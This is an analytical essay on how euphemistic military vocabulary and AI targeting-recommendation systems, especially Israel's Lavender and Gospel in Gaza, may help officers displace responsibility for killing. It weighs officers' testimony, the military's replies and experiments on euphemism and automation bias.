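The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller objects that autonomous weapons decide nothing and only execute rules that people have given them. Renic and Schwarz call this true but incomplete, because such systems learn from data and nobody writes out all their rules. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025) continues the argument with him. The history they rely on partly supports Heller. People in Washington and Saigon chose to reward body counts and define the enemy loosely, and those choices would have killed civilians however anyone processed the data. Renic and Schwarz also picked cases that ended in atrocity or grave abuse. Collateral damage estimates and no-strike lists are systematic too, and a fair test should include the strikes that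 such procedures prevented.

### What paper could already do

In 1968, a military staff could have carried out the whole targeting cycle for the furniture workshop on paper. Analysts could have classed it as an arms depot, and a commander could have signed the order, allowing everyone below him to treat the decision as his. Each specialist could have checked only his own page of the file, and headquarters could have judged them all by the number of depots destroyed. If an officer today says that he only checked his part, or that his superiors wanted more targets, the software is not necessarily the reason.

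Staffs that worked on paper needed people to find the targets, which took labor. Lozowick describes the reference books in Eichmann's building, where staff looked up how many Jews lived in each community. But the books gave only totals, and to find the people, officials had to register them household by household. In the workshop's case, somebody would have had to notice the trucks. Relying on people limited how many targets a staff could produce, and it let a doubtful officer usually find the person who had nominated a target and ask why. A program that searches everyone's data loosens that limit and may leave the officer with nobody to ask.

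## What do terms such as "target package" and "servicing a target" do to the people who use them?

The vocabulary of targeting is older than targeting software, and the best account of how such a vocabulary affects the people who use it comes from nuclear planning. In the summer of 1984 Carol Cohn, an American college teacher, attended a two-week workshop taught by "defense intellectuals", the civilians who worked out the theory behind American nuclear strategy. She then spent a year at the host university's center for defense technology and arms control, listening to arguments and interviewing graduate students at different stages of their training. In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987) she described what she heard and how it changed her own thinking.

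### A year among the nuclear strategists

Nuclear strategists called an attack on cities "countervalue". A "clean bomb" released more of its energy as blast and less as radiation, so "clean" described the reduced radiation and ignored the people the blast would kill. A "surgically clean" strike would supposedly destroy the enemy's missiles or command centers without significantly harming anything else. Official American estimates of the deaths from such a strike ranged from 2 million to 50 million.

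Cohn liked many of the analysts who talked this way and found them unusually decent. They could also recognize a euphemism when someone else used it. When Ronald Reagan named the MX missile, which would carry ten warheads, "the Peacekeeper", the analysts scorned the name, but they themselves called the missile a "damage limitation weapon".

Cohn had thought of the acronyms mainly as useful shorthand, but she found they were fun to say. They were snappy, knowing them made her an insider, and the more she talked about nuclear war the less it frightened her. For a while she tried asking her questions in plain English, but the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded, so she gave up and learned to say "escalation dominance" and "subholocaust engagements". She then found that she could no longer express some of her concerns. The vocabulary had no word for peace, for example. The nearest term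 was "strategic stability", which meant a balance between numbers and types of weapons, and anyone who said "peace" sounded like an activist instead of an expert. She could discuss nuclear weapons for days without thinking about the people they would burn.

Cohn came to believe that the words were only part of the trouble. She analyzed a published argument that imagined a world in which each superpower had only single-warhead missiles. Destroying one enemy silo takes about two warheads, so an attacker would use up two missiles for each one he destroyed. The writer concluded that the aggressor "ends up worse off than the aggressed". He would have fewer missiles left, but the other country would have just suffered perhaps a thousand nuclear explosions. Saying "mass murder" instead of "collateral damage" would not repair the argument, because the writer counted only weapons. Cohn also doubted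 that the language drove policy. She thought officials more often used it to justify decisions they had made for other reasons.

Her evidence is one person's testimony, and the jargon was not the only influence on her that year. The workshop also offered luxurious rooms, a large fee and lunches beside prominent political figures. But the change happened even though she arrived as a critic and was on guard against it.

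Colleen Larkin, a scholar of nuclear strategy, had a similar experience even though she had read Cohn's warning as an undergraduate. Larkin (2025) writes in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited* that she has become "inoculated" to the language and has caught herself feeling frustrated with outsiders who recoil from it. She also recalls a discussion of civilian deaths in a "limited" nuclear war that nearly brought professionals to blows, so experts can still raise the questions that Cohn found hard to ask. Larkin defends insider language as normal in any field and leaves open whether sanitized words make leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons.

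### What targeting terms leave out

The nuclear strategists never saw anyone carry out their plans, but targeting staff in a war see it daily. Much of their official vocabulary is public, in the Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021). The military revises it often, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library* now lists a December 2025 edition. Bandura collected a list of slang from the American drone program, much of it borrowed from sport. The table sorts the official terms and the slang by what they leave out.

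| Left out | Term | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim | target | an "entity or object" that performs a function for the threat and that the military may attack or act on in some other way | Department of Defense |
| The victim | target folder | the file of intelligence for planning and executing action against one target | Department of Defense |
| The victim | baseball card | the summary of information that places a suspect on a watchlist | Bandura |
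| The victim | personality strike, signature strike | an attack on a known person; an attack on unknown people whose behavior fits a profile | Bandura |
| The act | service, prosecute | to attack (a target) | common military usage |
| The agent | uninhabited aerial vehicle, bird | an armed drone | Bandura |
| The agent | stick monkey | a drone's sensor operator | Bandura |
| The result | collateral damage | unintended or incidental harm to people or objects that are not lawful targets | Department of Defense |
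| The result | touchdown, jackpot | a successful strike | Bandura |

The dictionary's entries on targets don't include "target package", but they use "target folder" for much the same thing. Both terms are dull names for a file. The word "target" matters more because it covers a man and a radar equally well. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Target Development*, which summarizes a 2016 manual of the Joint Chiefs, a target can be a facility, an individual, a piece of equipment, an organization or something virtual such as a website. The manual's example of an individual is the chief accountant of a terrorist group. Joint Staff slides released to the American Civil Liberties Union also list "individual" alongside "installation", "equipment" and "behavior". Because targets are defined by their function, the accountant is in the file for the money he handles. Other facts about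 him, such as whether he lives above his mother's shop, would be included only if they affected the choice of bomb.

People also service boilers and prosecute thieves, so the verbs used for attacking a target don't indicate whether anyone will die. One sentence in NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), requires precautions in "any target prosecution" to avoid "incidental loss of civilian life". It describes the harm plainly but uses jargon for the attack that causes it. Military language can also be direct. The American dictionary includes "kill" and "destroy" in a list of verbs that often need no special definition, and soldiers commonly call the steps from finding a target to striking it the "kill chain".

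Grammar can remove the person who acts. The dictionary defines a "scheduled target" as one on which fires "are scheduled for prosecution at a specified time". That phrase doesn't identify who schedules or prosecutes, and the noun "fires", which means the use of weapons to create a lethal or nonlethal effect, doesn't identify who uses the weapons. Bandura's driver also left out the person responsible by saying that a telephone pole had struck the car. The dictionary has a good reason to omit the person, since different officers do the scheduling in different units, but that reason doesn't apply to an officer reporting on a particular strike.

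The main term for the result is "collateral damage". Its official dictionary definition in January 2002, reprinted in The Village Voice's *Greater Vocabulary for Greater World Power!*, included a sentence stating that such damage is not unlawful so long as it is not excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Anyone who looked up the term therefore also found a legal defense. The sentence about lawfulness was gone by 2021, perhaps because the dictionary's rules now require definitions without doctrine. Both versions refer to injury or damage to "persons or objects", and neither mentions death. The 2021 edition also classes collateral damage as a form of "collateral effect", which it defines as an effect on "objects" alone. Read literally, this makes a child's death an effect on an object. That is probably a drafting error, but an editor who had the child in mind would have been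 more likely to notice it.

Bandura thought nobody could tell from the "sanitised, playful" slang of drone crews that their missions were to kill. That is fair for "uninhabited aerial vehicle" but less fair for "jackpot". Everyone in the room knows that "jackpot" means the strike has succeeded, and the word presents the killing as a win more than it conceals it. "Stick monkey" mocks the operator and has nothing to do with the victim. Bandura also acknowledged that secrecy had left little information about drone pilots' attitudes. His list is evidence that people used these words, but not of how the words affected them.

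### "Target bank", "decision support" and "human in the loop"

Some newer terms describe the work of finding and approving targets instead of the attack itself. Israeli officers call the stock of targets they hold ready for attack a "target bank". Unlike "list", the word "bank" suggests an account that should not be left empty. A commander who hears that the bank is running low will naturally ask his staff to fill it, but the number may have fallen because the air force has already hit everything worth hitting.

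Nadibaidze and colleagues objected that the word "support" in "decision support" assumes the software helps. The word "decision" is vague. Hospitals also use "decision support" for programs that warn doctors about drug interactions, so a legislator who sees the term in a budget can't tell what officers will be deciding. The term does distinguish the software from autonomous weapons, and staff need some name for that difference.

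"Human in the loop" comes from engineering, where it means that a person takes part in a process that a machine would otherwise run alone. Because the phrase describes only the person's position in the process, it applies equally to an officer who approves every file within seconds and one who sends half of them back. It also presents the person as a component of the machine's process. "An officer decides, with a program's advice" could describe the same arrangement, and it would prompt a listener to ask how the officer decides.

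### Experiments on euphemism

In *Controlling the narrative*, Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021) studied 1,906 US residents and found that participants judged the same action more favorably when the researchers described it with an agreeable term such as "enhanced interrogation" instead of a disagreeable one such as "torture". In a conference abstract of the same title, Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2022) reported that describing the action in more detail reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. Participants also regarded both kinds of wording as largely truthful, and they considered people who used them more trustworthy and moral than liars. Speakers can therefore use euphemisms to influence an audience without much damage to their reputation.

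*Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool*, a study of corporate conduct, found a similar effect when different groups read plain or euphemistic versions of six scenarios. The euphemisms made unethical practices more acceptable and also made ethical actions look better.

These findings fit the public better than they fit targeting staff. A person who reads "enhanced interrogation" may picture something milder than torture, which would explain why details weaken the effect. Walker's participants also knew nothing about the speaker's biases or interests, as he explained in PsyPost's *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs*. A television viewer who hears that the air force has serviced forty targets is in much the same position. But the analyst who assembled one of the forty files knows the address, the bomb and the casualty estimate, so "serviced"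 can mislead him less.

Judging a description is also different from doing harm, but one experiment that Bandura cited in 1999 did measure conduct. Adults behaved much more cruelly when the researchers gave assaults a sporting name than when they called them aggression. That result suggests that a term like "touchdown" may not be harmless, though the adults were not soldiers and were not killing anyone. The experiments also expose people to a word only briefly, whereas Cohn and Larkin describe what happened over a year or more. Their accounts suggest that insiders know what the words mean but stop thinking about it, a change that an hour-long experiment would probably miss.

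### Which terms does precision justify?

The official justification for technical language is that a force needs a common vocabulary that everyone understands the same way. The Department of Defense has kept a dictionary since 1948 and now adds a term only where ordinary dictionaries are inadequate. Many of the entries meet that test. To "suppress" an air-defense radar is to reduce its performance temporarily. A crew may be able to do that by jamming it, so "destroy" would be the wrong order. "Engage" is often more accurate than "kill", since the target may be a website. Crews sharing a crowded radio channel also need short, fixed codes that are hard to mishear, which could justify even "jackpot".

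Legal clarity is a stronger defense, because some of the coldest terms protect people. The Department of Defense's *Damage Estimate Methodology*, the 2015 instruction behind the casualty estimate for the furniture workshop, contains long passages on the "no-strike entity". The term obscures a hospital as much as "target" obscures an accountant, but its purpose is to keep the hospital from being bombed. Under the 2016 manual, a terrorist network is the adversary and not a target, so staff must name a particular company or person and explain what it does for the network. This restrains anyone who wants to bomb "the terrorists". Because the same kind of wording can save lives, abstraction can't be the whole problem.

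The defense doesn't cover "service" or "prosecute", because "attack" is as short, more exact, and the term used in the law of war. It doesn't cover "surgical" either, because that word describes the result of a strike before anyone has checked it. It partly covers "collateral damage". Staff need a category that includes both people and buildings, but they could write "two civilians killed" in the report on a particular strike. NATO's sentence shows that doctrine can also refer to civilian deaths in plain words.

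### What machine recommendations add

Most of this vocabulary did not depend on software. Staffs wrote about targets and collateral damage on paper, and the experiments on euphemism did not test whether a word affects people more when a program supplies it. There is no good evidence that machine recommendations have strengthened euphemistic labeling of the victim, the act or the result.

Automated systems have probably made it easier to hide who made a targeting decision. An officer who wanted to keep people out of a sentence used to need the passive voice, as in "the workshop was nominated". He can now write "the system nominated the workshop". That sentence is more or less true, and because it names an agent, the reader has less reason to ask who chose the data or who accepted the result.

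Software also fixes the words in advance. Palantir's *Collateral Concerns*, documentation for its military software, describes standard data types for the doctrine's checks on unintended harm, including "collateral concern" lists and candidates. An analyst who has to choose from a menu can't write "the bakery where the night shift sleeps" unless the menu includes it. Designers could also make each file state how many people live next to the target. Walker's results suggest that such details would weaken the euphemisms around them, so the software's effect depends partly on what its designers choose to display.

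## What did Israeli intelligence officers say about working with Lavender and the Gospel?

The fullest testimony from people who approved targets proposed by software comes from Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war in Gaza. Yuval Abraham, a journalist in Jerusalem, interviewed them for +972 Magazine, in English, and Local Call, in Hebrew, two small publications critical of Israel's occupation of the Palestinian territories. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) draws on interviews with seven current and former members of the intelligence community, including people from military intelligence and the air force. *‘Lavender’* (April 2024) draws on interviews with six intelligence officers, all of whom had served in the war and worked with software that generated targets. Abraham withheld all the sources' names, and in the second article he identified five of them only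 as A. to E. Readers can't tell whether anyone spoke for both articles, so the two rest on between seven and thirteen people.

### What each system does

The Gospel, *Habsora* in Hebrew, recommends buildings to bomb, including private homes where the army believes that a member of Hamas, or of the smaller group Palestinian Islamic Jihad, is living. People then review the recommendations. One source said that the system processed more data than tens of thousands of intelligence officers could. In 2019 the army set up a Targets Administrative Division, with hundreds of officers and soldiers, to produce targets faster with the help of AI. A source who had worked there said that the staff followed a checklist, had no time to examine any target in depth and felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they generated.

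The best-known figure about this work comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military. He told the news site Ynet in 2023 that the army used to create 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 11-day war of May 2021 "the machine produced 100 targets in one day." But the army struck 3,400 targets in 22 days in 2008, about 155 a day, long before the division he was describing existed, so people could find more than 50 a year in wartime. Kochavi was probably comparing the files that analysts prepared in quiet years with wartime output. The division also had several hundred people, who must account for some of the increase.

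Lavender proposes people as potential targets. According to the officers, it draws on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. The program uses data on known operatives of Hamas and Islamic Jihad to learn which characteristics they share, then looks for those characteristics in everyone else. It gives almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. The commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, described a very similar "target machine" in a book he published under a pen name in 2021. His examples of suspicious characteristics include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. People choose the first characteristics, and the program later finds others. People also choose the score above which a resident becomes a potential target.

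A third program, "Where's Daddy?", follows people Lavender has marked. The army's surveillance links residents to family houses, so this program and others like it can track thousands of people at once and alert an officer when one of them gets home. The officer then marks the house for bombing.

The officers said that Lavender sometimes marked people because they had a phone that once belonged to a Hamas fighter. Suppose a schoolteacher buys such a phone secondhand, and his score rises above the threshold. An officer listens to his voice, hears a man and approves the name. When the teacher goes home to his wife and children that evening, a system called "Where's Daddy?" sends an alert. Someone marks the house, and an aircraft bombs it before dawn, without anyone having checked who used to own the phone.

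### The officer's share of the work

According to the officers, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes in earlier wars. An officer who proposed such a strike had to gather evidence that the man held a senior position and find out where he lived and when he was there. Analysts could do this by hand for a few dozen people. After Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted 240 on 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank, as a target who could be bombed at home. Analysts could not investigate tens of thousands of men one by one, so the army turned to Lavender.

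People therefore widened the definition of a target first and then needed software to act on it. The war of May 2021 supports this reading. "Col. Yoav", who commanded Unit 8200's AI center, said in a 2023 lecture that the army had used a program to find militants in that war, and Kochavi's figure of 100 targets a day comes from the same war. Yet sources told Abraham that the air force ran out of targets of military value after ten days. In 2023 the military attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, more than 400 a day, and did not run out. The programs may have improved in two years, but the army had also decided that the home of a low-ranking fighter was worth bombing.

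About two weeks into the war, after staff had checked several hundred of Lavender's choices by hand and accepted its error rate, the army authorized officers to adopt its lists wholesale. After that, sources said, their superiors essentially asked them to treat a marked name as an order. They did not have to find out why the program had chosen someone or look at the intelligence behind the choice. For suspected junior militants, the only remaining check was to confirm that the target was a man. The armed wings have no women, so a woman on the list meant that the program had probably made a mistake. B., a senior officer, said he made this check by voice in 20 seconds.

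Abraham writes in his summary that officers normally spent 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a bombing. B. himself said only that he spent 20 seconds "at this stage" and that permission to bomb still depended on an estimate of civilian harm. His figures suggest that lack of time does not fully explain why the check was so short. He made "dozens" a day, and forty checks of 20 seconds take less than 14 minutes. Even ten minutes on each would have fitted into a seven-hour shift, if he had no other duties. The check was short mainly because the army required so little of it. B. said that he had "zero added value as a human", apart from being a stamp of approval.

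Four of the six officers said Lavender had marked 37,000 people. B. explained that this was a peak and that the number depended on where the army set the threshold. On days with too few targets, he said, they attacked people with lower scores. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender began to mark police officers and civil defense workers. The figure is therefore a count of potential targets at one setting, and the army did not bomb them all. Andersin (2025) makes the figure sound firmer in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, a peer-reviewed article, by attributing "at least 37,000" to the two publications, where Abraham had written "as many as".

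One officer said he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system without asking anyone, after noticing that the number of attacks had fallen. This made sense to him at the time, but in retrospect he thought it was a serious decision, and one that more senior people did not make. The names may have come from Lavender, but by his account he added them without instructions from a program or a superior.

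The sources disagree about how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. E. said it went on for only the first week or two and that the army stopped mainly to save bombs. Other officers dated the blanket approval of Lavender's lists to about two weeks into the war, and one said the army loaded everyone Lavender had marked into the tracking programs some weeks after that. If E. is right, the bombing stopped at about the time the approval began. Officers in different rooms may have seen different parts of the war, but the six sources' accounts conflict too much for anyone to work out from them how many strikes followed this procedure.

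### The testimony sorted by mechanism

The table below sorts the officers' statements by Bandura's mechanisms and adds three motives he did not list. "Power targets" were high-rises and public buildings that, according to several sources, the army bombed mainly to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas.

| Mechanism or motive | Statement | Speaker | Part played by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement of responsibility | superiors asked officers to treat a name from Lavender as an order | several, 2024 | direct |
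| Diffusion of responsibility | "we" marked the houses, and the air force bombed them at 5 a.m. | B., 2024 | adds a step to a task that people already divided |
| Euphemistic labeling | the army called the high-rises "power targets" | several, 2023 | none |
| Moral justification | one floor linked to Hamas justified bringing down a whole tower | several, 2023 | none |
| Advantageous comparison | bombing junior militants was "more ethical" than toppling towers for deterrence | unnamed, 2024 | none |
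| Advantageous comparison | a statistical program is more trustworthy than a grieving soldier | B., 2024 | direct |
| Dehumanization | low-ranking men were "garbage targets" | unnamed, 2024 | none |
| Dehumanization | the army treated mistakes "statistically" | unnamed, 2024 | direct |
| Distortion of consequences | officers moved on without learning whom a strike on a junior militant had killed | several, 2024 | indirect, by supplying the next target |
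| Attribution of blame | Hamas puts its fighters and tunnels among civilians | all six, 2024 | none |
| Revenge | the atmosphere was "painful and vindictive" | B., with similar remarks from A. and D., 2024 | none |
| Pressure from above | superiors shouted "Bring us more targets" | B., 2024 | indirect, by making the demand easier to meet |
| Thrift | the army did not want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people | C., 2024 | none |

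Much of what the officers described could have happened without either system, although the army may have needed them to find enough people to bomb. All six said that the massacres of 7 October had greatly influenced the policy on whom to bomb and how many civilians could die. D., an intelligence officer drafted after the attack, spoke of "hysteria in the professional ranks" and said that the policy was so permissive that he saw an element of revenge in it, though he said nobody explicitly told them that revenge was the goal. A. remembered an order to hit Hamas whatever the cost.

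The pressure to produce resembles that of the American body count in Vietnam, except that superiors rewarded targets instead of bodies. Software makes a difference here because analysts eventually run out of names, however hard a colonel pushes them, but Lavender's users could always lower the threshold and get more. C. said that when the army called off an attack, officers moved straight on to the next name, because "the targets never end". An officer who knows that thousands of names are waiting has little reason to spend an hour on one doubtful case.

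B. said that everyone in his unit, including him, had lost people on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical program far more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." He may well have been right to fear a grieving soldier's judgment, and Arkin's case for machines rests on the same fear. But "easier" describes how killing felt to B., not whether the program chose correctly. The program also didn't keep grief out of the process, because it applied decisions made by people in the mood that he and D. described. Those people chose the threshold, decided that low-ranking men could be killed at home and decided how many of their neighbors could be killed with them.

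### The military's answer

The Guardian published the military's fullest reply as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The military said that Lavender is "not a system, but simply a database" that combines intelligence from several sources to keep its information on members of armed groups current, and that it is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It denied using any artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. The military said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm. It accused Hamas of fighting from homes, hospitals, mosques and schools, and "outright" rejected the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people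 in their homes.

Some of this reply concerns rules that the officers may or may not have followed. But the officers said that the army itself had reduced the check on junior militants to listening for a man's voice, not that they had broken the rules. The two accounts therefore contradict each other about what the army required in autumn 2023, and its written orders from those weeks would be better evidence than either.

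The officers and the military also disagree about what Lavender is. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that their accounts are partly compatible, since an intelligence database that displays persons of interest as a layer, perhaps on a map, fits much of what both describe. The scores are harder to reconcile. "Col. Yoav" told an audience at Tel Aviv University that the army's program found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and that staff ranked the results and set a threshold for attack. Such a program tries to predict whether a person is a militant. It may not have been Lavender, but the military denied using any system of that kind. Either the military had stopped using the program within months, or its denial is false or relies on an unusual sense of "predict".

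Spokespeople acknowledged the tools more readily in other settings. Nover's *Israel's lethal AI* reports that the military did not deny to CNN that Lavender exists, but repeated that it did not use AI to identify terrorists. A few days after the second article appeared, the military spokesman Nadav Shoshani publicly defended using Lavender to collect and analyze information about suspected Hamas targets (UPI, 2024). The military had openly advertised the Gospel in November 2023, announcing that the system used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", and a senior intelligence official promised great damage to the enemy and minimal harm to civilians.

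According to Opinio Juris, the Israeli legal scholar Tal Mimran claims that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers analyze the recommendations more carefully in a later "target room", and that lawyers and commanders sometimes send machine-proposed targets back. If so, B.'s 20-second check was not the army's last chance to catch a mistake. But Mimran describes the system in general. A., who worked in a target operation room, said that the legal department had given sweeping approval for strikes on Hamas soldiers among civilians. If lawyers had already approved such strikes as a class, they may have had little left to examine in each case.

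### How much of it others could confirm

Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' accounts. Abraham's editors had shared the same accounts with the Guardian before publication, so the Guardian's article is not independent corroboration. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, says that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the military's systems, but that the available evidence suggests a preference for speed over accuracy. Andersin also calls the reporting difficult to verify. In *When Algorithms Decide Who is a Target*, Kozlovski (2024) analyzed the ethics of the officers' story without trying to corroborate it. He wrote that even if the story was inaccurate, it would still show how an army might soon use such systems. Articles that rely on the same six officers make their story more familiar but do not corroborate it.

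Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. This supports the officers who doubted the programs, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent checking a name.

Public statements and figures support much of what the officers said about policy. On 9 October 2023 the military's spokesman, Daniel Hagari, said the emphasis was "on damage and not on accuracy". The air force's chief of staff said it had attacked neighborhoods on a large scale and "not in a surgical manner". By the military's count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it struck in the first five days were power targets. United Nations figures show that more than half of the people killed in the first month belonged to 1,340 families, as one would expect if the army was bombing homes. C. and two other officers said the army used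 only unguided bombs on junior militants, and CNN reported an American intelligence estimate that about 45 percent of the munitions Israel had dropped were unguided. The military replied that a clear majority were precision-guided, which does not rule out the officers' account. None of this evidence shows which homes a program had proposed.

The officers also had reasons to shape their accounts, which they gave months after the first strikes. Someone who has helped to kill families may prefer to remember that he was a rubber stamp, that the orders came from above and the machine decided. Bandura described excuses like these. The officers had also chosen to speak to a critical journalist, so colleagues who were content with the procedure are probably missing.

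Some of the accounts incriminate the speaker or defend the software. The man who added 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative incriminated himself. B. praised the program's coldness, and another officer defended relying on it for junior targets because an army at war has no time to investigate everyone. The officers also conceded that Hamas uses civilian buildings and ambulances. B. said he had come forward partly because he thought the bombing would endanger Israelis later. In the closing part of the second article, which Green Social Thought reposted, another officer said he had come forward because of a particular strike. His unit learned that a target was at home at 8 p.m., and the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., by which time the man had moved elsewhere with his family. Two other families with children were in the building. This account doesn't blame the software,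 since the mistake was that nobody checked the man's location again during those seven hours.

### What the testimony can show

The testimony is good evidence that some Israeli officers approved killings on a program's recommendation after very little checking, and that at least one of them found this easier than deciding for himself. It is poor evidence of how often this happened, and the 20-second figure is one man's description of one step. We also can't use it to separate the effect of the software from that of the policy, because the army adopted the blanket approval of Lavender's lists within weeks of a massacre, when it had already decided to bomb junior fighters at home and its officers wanted to retaliate. In an interview with Democracy Now!, Abraham attributed the deaths of whole families to the targeting systems combined with an "extremely permissive" bombing policy.

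The officers' accounts suggest that machine recommendations made it easier for officers to displace responsibility and gave them a new way to compare themselves favorably. The software helped the army act on the desire for revenge and the demand for more targets, but the accounts don't suggest that it created either.

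## Do people hand responsibility to a machine that recommends a target?

Some of the Israeli officers described approving a name from Lavender as little more than a formality. That sounds like displacement of responsibility, but Bandura had human superiors in mind, and a program lacks some of the powers that let people ease their conscience by deferring to a superior.

### What a superior can do that a program cannot

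Bandura drew on Milgram's obedience experiments and wrote that people will do things they normally condemn if a legitimate authority accepts responsibility for the effects. A sergeant who doubts an order can ask his captain, and if the captain says "That's on me", the sergeant can blame him. The captain can bear that responsibility because a court can try him. Bandura also noted that authorities seldom accept responsibility so openly, since doing so would incriminate them. They prefer hints that they can deny later, though the sergeant usually still knows who wanted the thing done.

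A program can't accept responsibility, and the word "recommended" on a screen doesn't specify who will be held accountable for a mistake. An officer who says "the system chose him" may therefore mean several things.

An officer who says he relied on a targeting system may mean that his commander told him to. In that case the commander is the authority, and this is the ordinary displacement of responsibility that Bandura described. He may instead mean that the program had more information than he did, which can be a fair excuse. An officer who bombs the wrong house because of an outdated map has made a factual mistake, and we would not accuse him of switching off his conscience unless he had reason to distrust the map. The excuse covers facts he could not check, such as who owned a phone last year, but not the judgment that killing one junior fighter justifies killing a family, because no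 one could find that in the data.

A person who acts on a machine's recommendation of a target may feel that the computer made the decision. Mary Cummings, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed an explanation for that feeling.

### Cummings's moral buffer

Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argued that a computer interface can become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves ethically from what they do. Her argument begins with physical distance, since someone who redirects a cruise missile from 1,000 miles away sees a display and never the people underneath. The display can also be misleadingly cheerful, as in a military mission-planning program she reproduced, whose help feature was a happy cartoon dog.

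Users begin to treat the software as an agent with a will of its own, especially when it acts without them and gives them little feedback. Airline pilots, for example, ask of their flight computers, "What is it doing?" If the software is usually right, users follow it as a rule of thumb, and it gains an authority that its designers never intended. Cummings's example was APACHE, a hospital program that estimates when further treatment is futile. Its designers wanted doctors only to consult it, but an overworked doctor could come to follow it by default and tell himself that the computer had turned off the life support.

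People who feel that the computer decided will feel less accountable and may deliberate less. Cummings feared that commanders would retarget missiles within minutes, whereas older weapons had required months of planning.

Cummings distinguished the moral buffer from moral disengagement, though she considered them related. Disengagement happens in a person, while the buffer is an artifact or process that makes it easier. Her idea also covers people whom Bandura's mechanism fits poorly. A general who is the most senior person in the room can't easily say he was following orders, but he can say he was following the machine's recommendation.

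Cummings ran no experiment of her own. She cited Milgram's finding that 70 percent of participants refused to give the shocks when they could see the victim, but only 35 percent refused when the victim was out of contact. She also cited the military psychologist Dave Grossman, who found almost no refusals to fire from long range. These findings concern distance, and bomber crews in 1943 were distant from their victims without any software. Her closest evidence about computers came from interviews with 29 male computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. Blaming a computer for its own error is different from feeling less responsible for a decision one made with its help. Her example of the doctor who blames APACHE was hypothetical.

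### Taking advice without passing the blame

The analyst who vets the furniture workshop may accept the program's nomination too readily and still feel that the decision was entirely hers, or she may feel that it was partly the program's. Whatever she feels, an investigator may blame her, her commander or the company that sold the software. Writers on military AI often treat evidence about overreliance, felt responsibility or blame as evidence about the other two.

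Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It concerns only whether a person follows the advice, and it can occur when nothing is morally at stake. In one experiment that Cummings describes, people monitored gauges with the help of an automated aid, and 39 out of 40 followed it when it was wrong, although they could have checked.

Soldiers may be less susceptible than the public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the American army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile, using features such as the shape of its tail. They then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the suggestion was right. They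 compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

On the easier pictures, where participants could check the advice against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. Those figures cover all trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. Cadets changed their answers about as often for the human analyst as for the AI, but they switched more often when told the source was thoroughly tested (8.5 percent of trials) than when told it was still in testing (4.6 percent).

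Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training explains the gap, though they concede they can't prove it. The gap remained when they controlled for practice scores, which were higher among the cadets. The cadets identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 percent, hardly better than guessing.

Rejecting a machine's correct advice can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. They also report that both cadets and members of the public failed to follow correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure probably overstates distrust, because it appears to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice.

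Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues at the University of New South Wales in Canberra tested whether labels imitating vision AI, software that marks and names objects on a screen, affect decisions to shoot. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (2026), officer cadets acted as gunners protecting colleagues at a checkpoint. They watched clips of about 20 seconds in which a person approached with a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera or phone. Some clips carried labels, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no significant difference to whether the 54 cadets fired correctly. The researchers suspected that the pictures were too clear, so they blurred and darkened them and tested 27 more cadets, but the labels still made no significant difference.

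The cadets made mistakes on their own. Using a model, the researchers estimated that, with clear pictures, cadets correctly shot a uniformed person holding a rifle 94 percent of the time but correctly held fire on one holding an oddly shaped camera only 32 percent of the time. Correct labels could have prevented many of those mistakes but did not significantly reduce them. Participants said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing one that was wrong.

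The second round was too small to rule out a real effect. In one scenario with blurred pictures, the model's estimated rate of correct decisions was 87 percent with a wrong label and 70 percent with no label, and even that 17-point gap was not statistically significant. Nearly half the participants in that round also said wrong labels had made their decisions worse.

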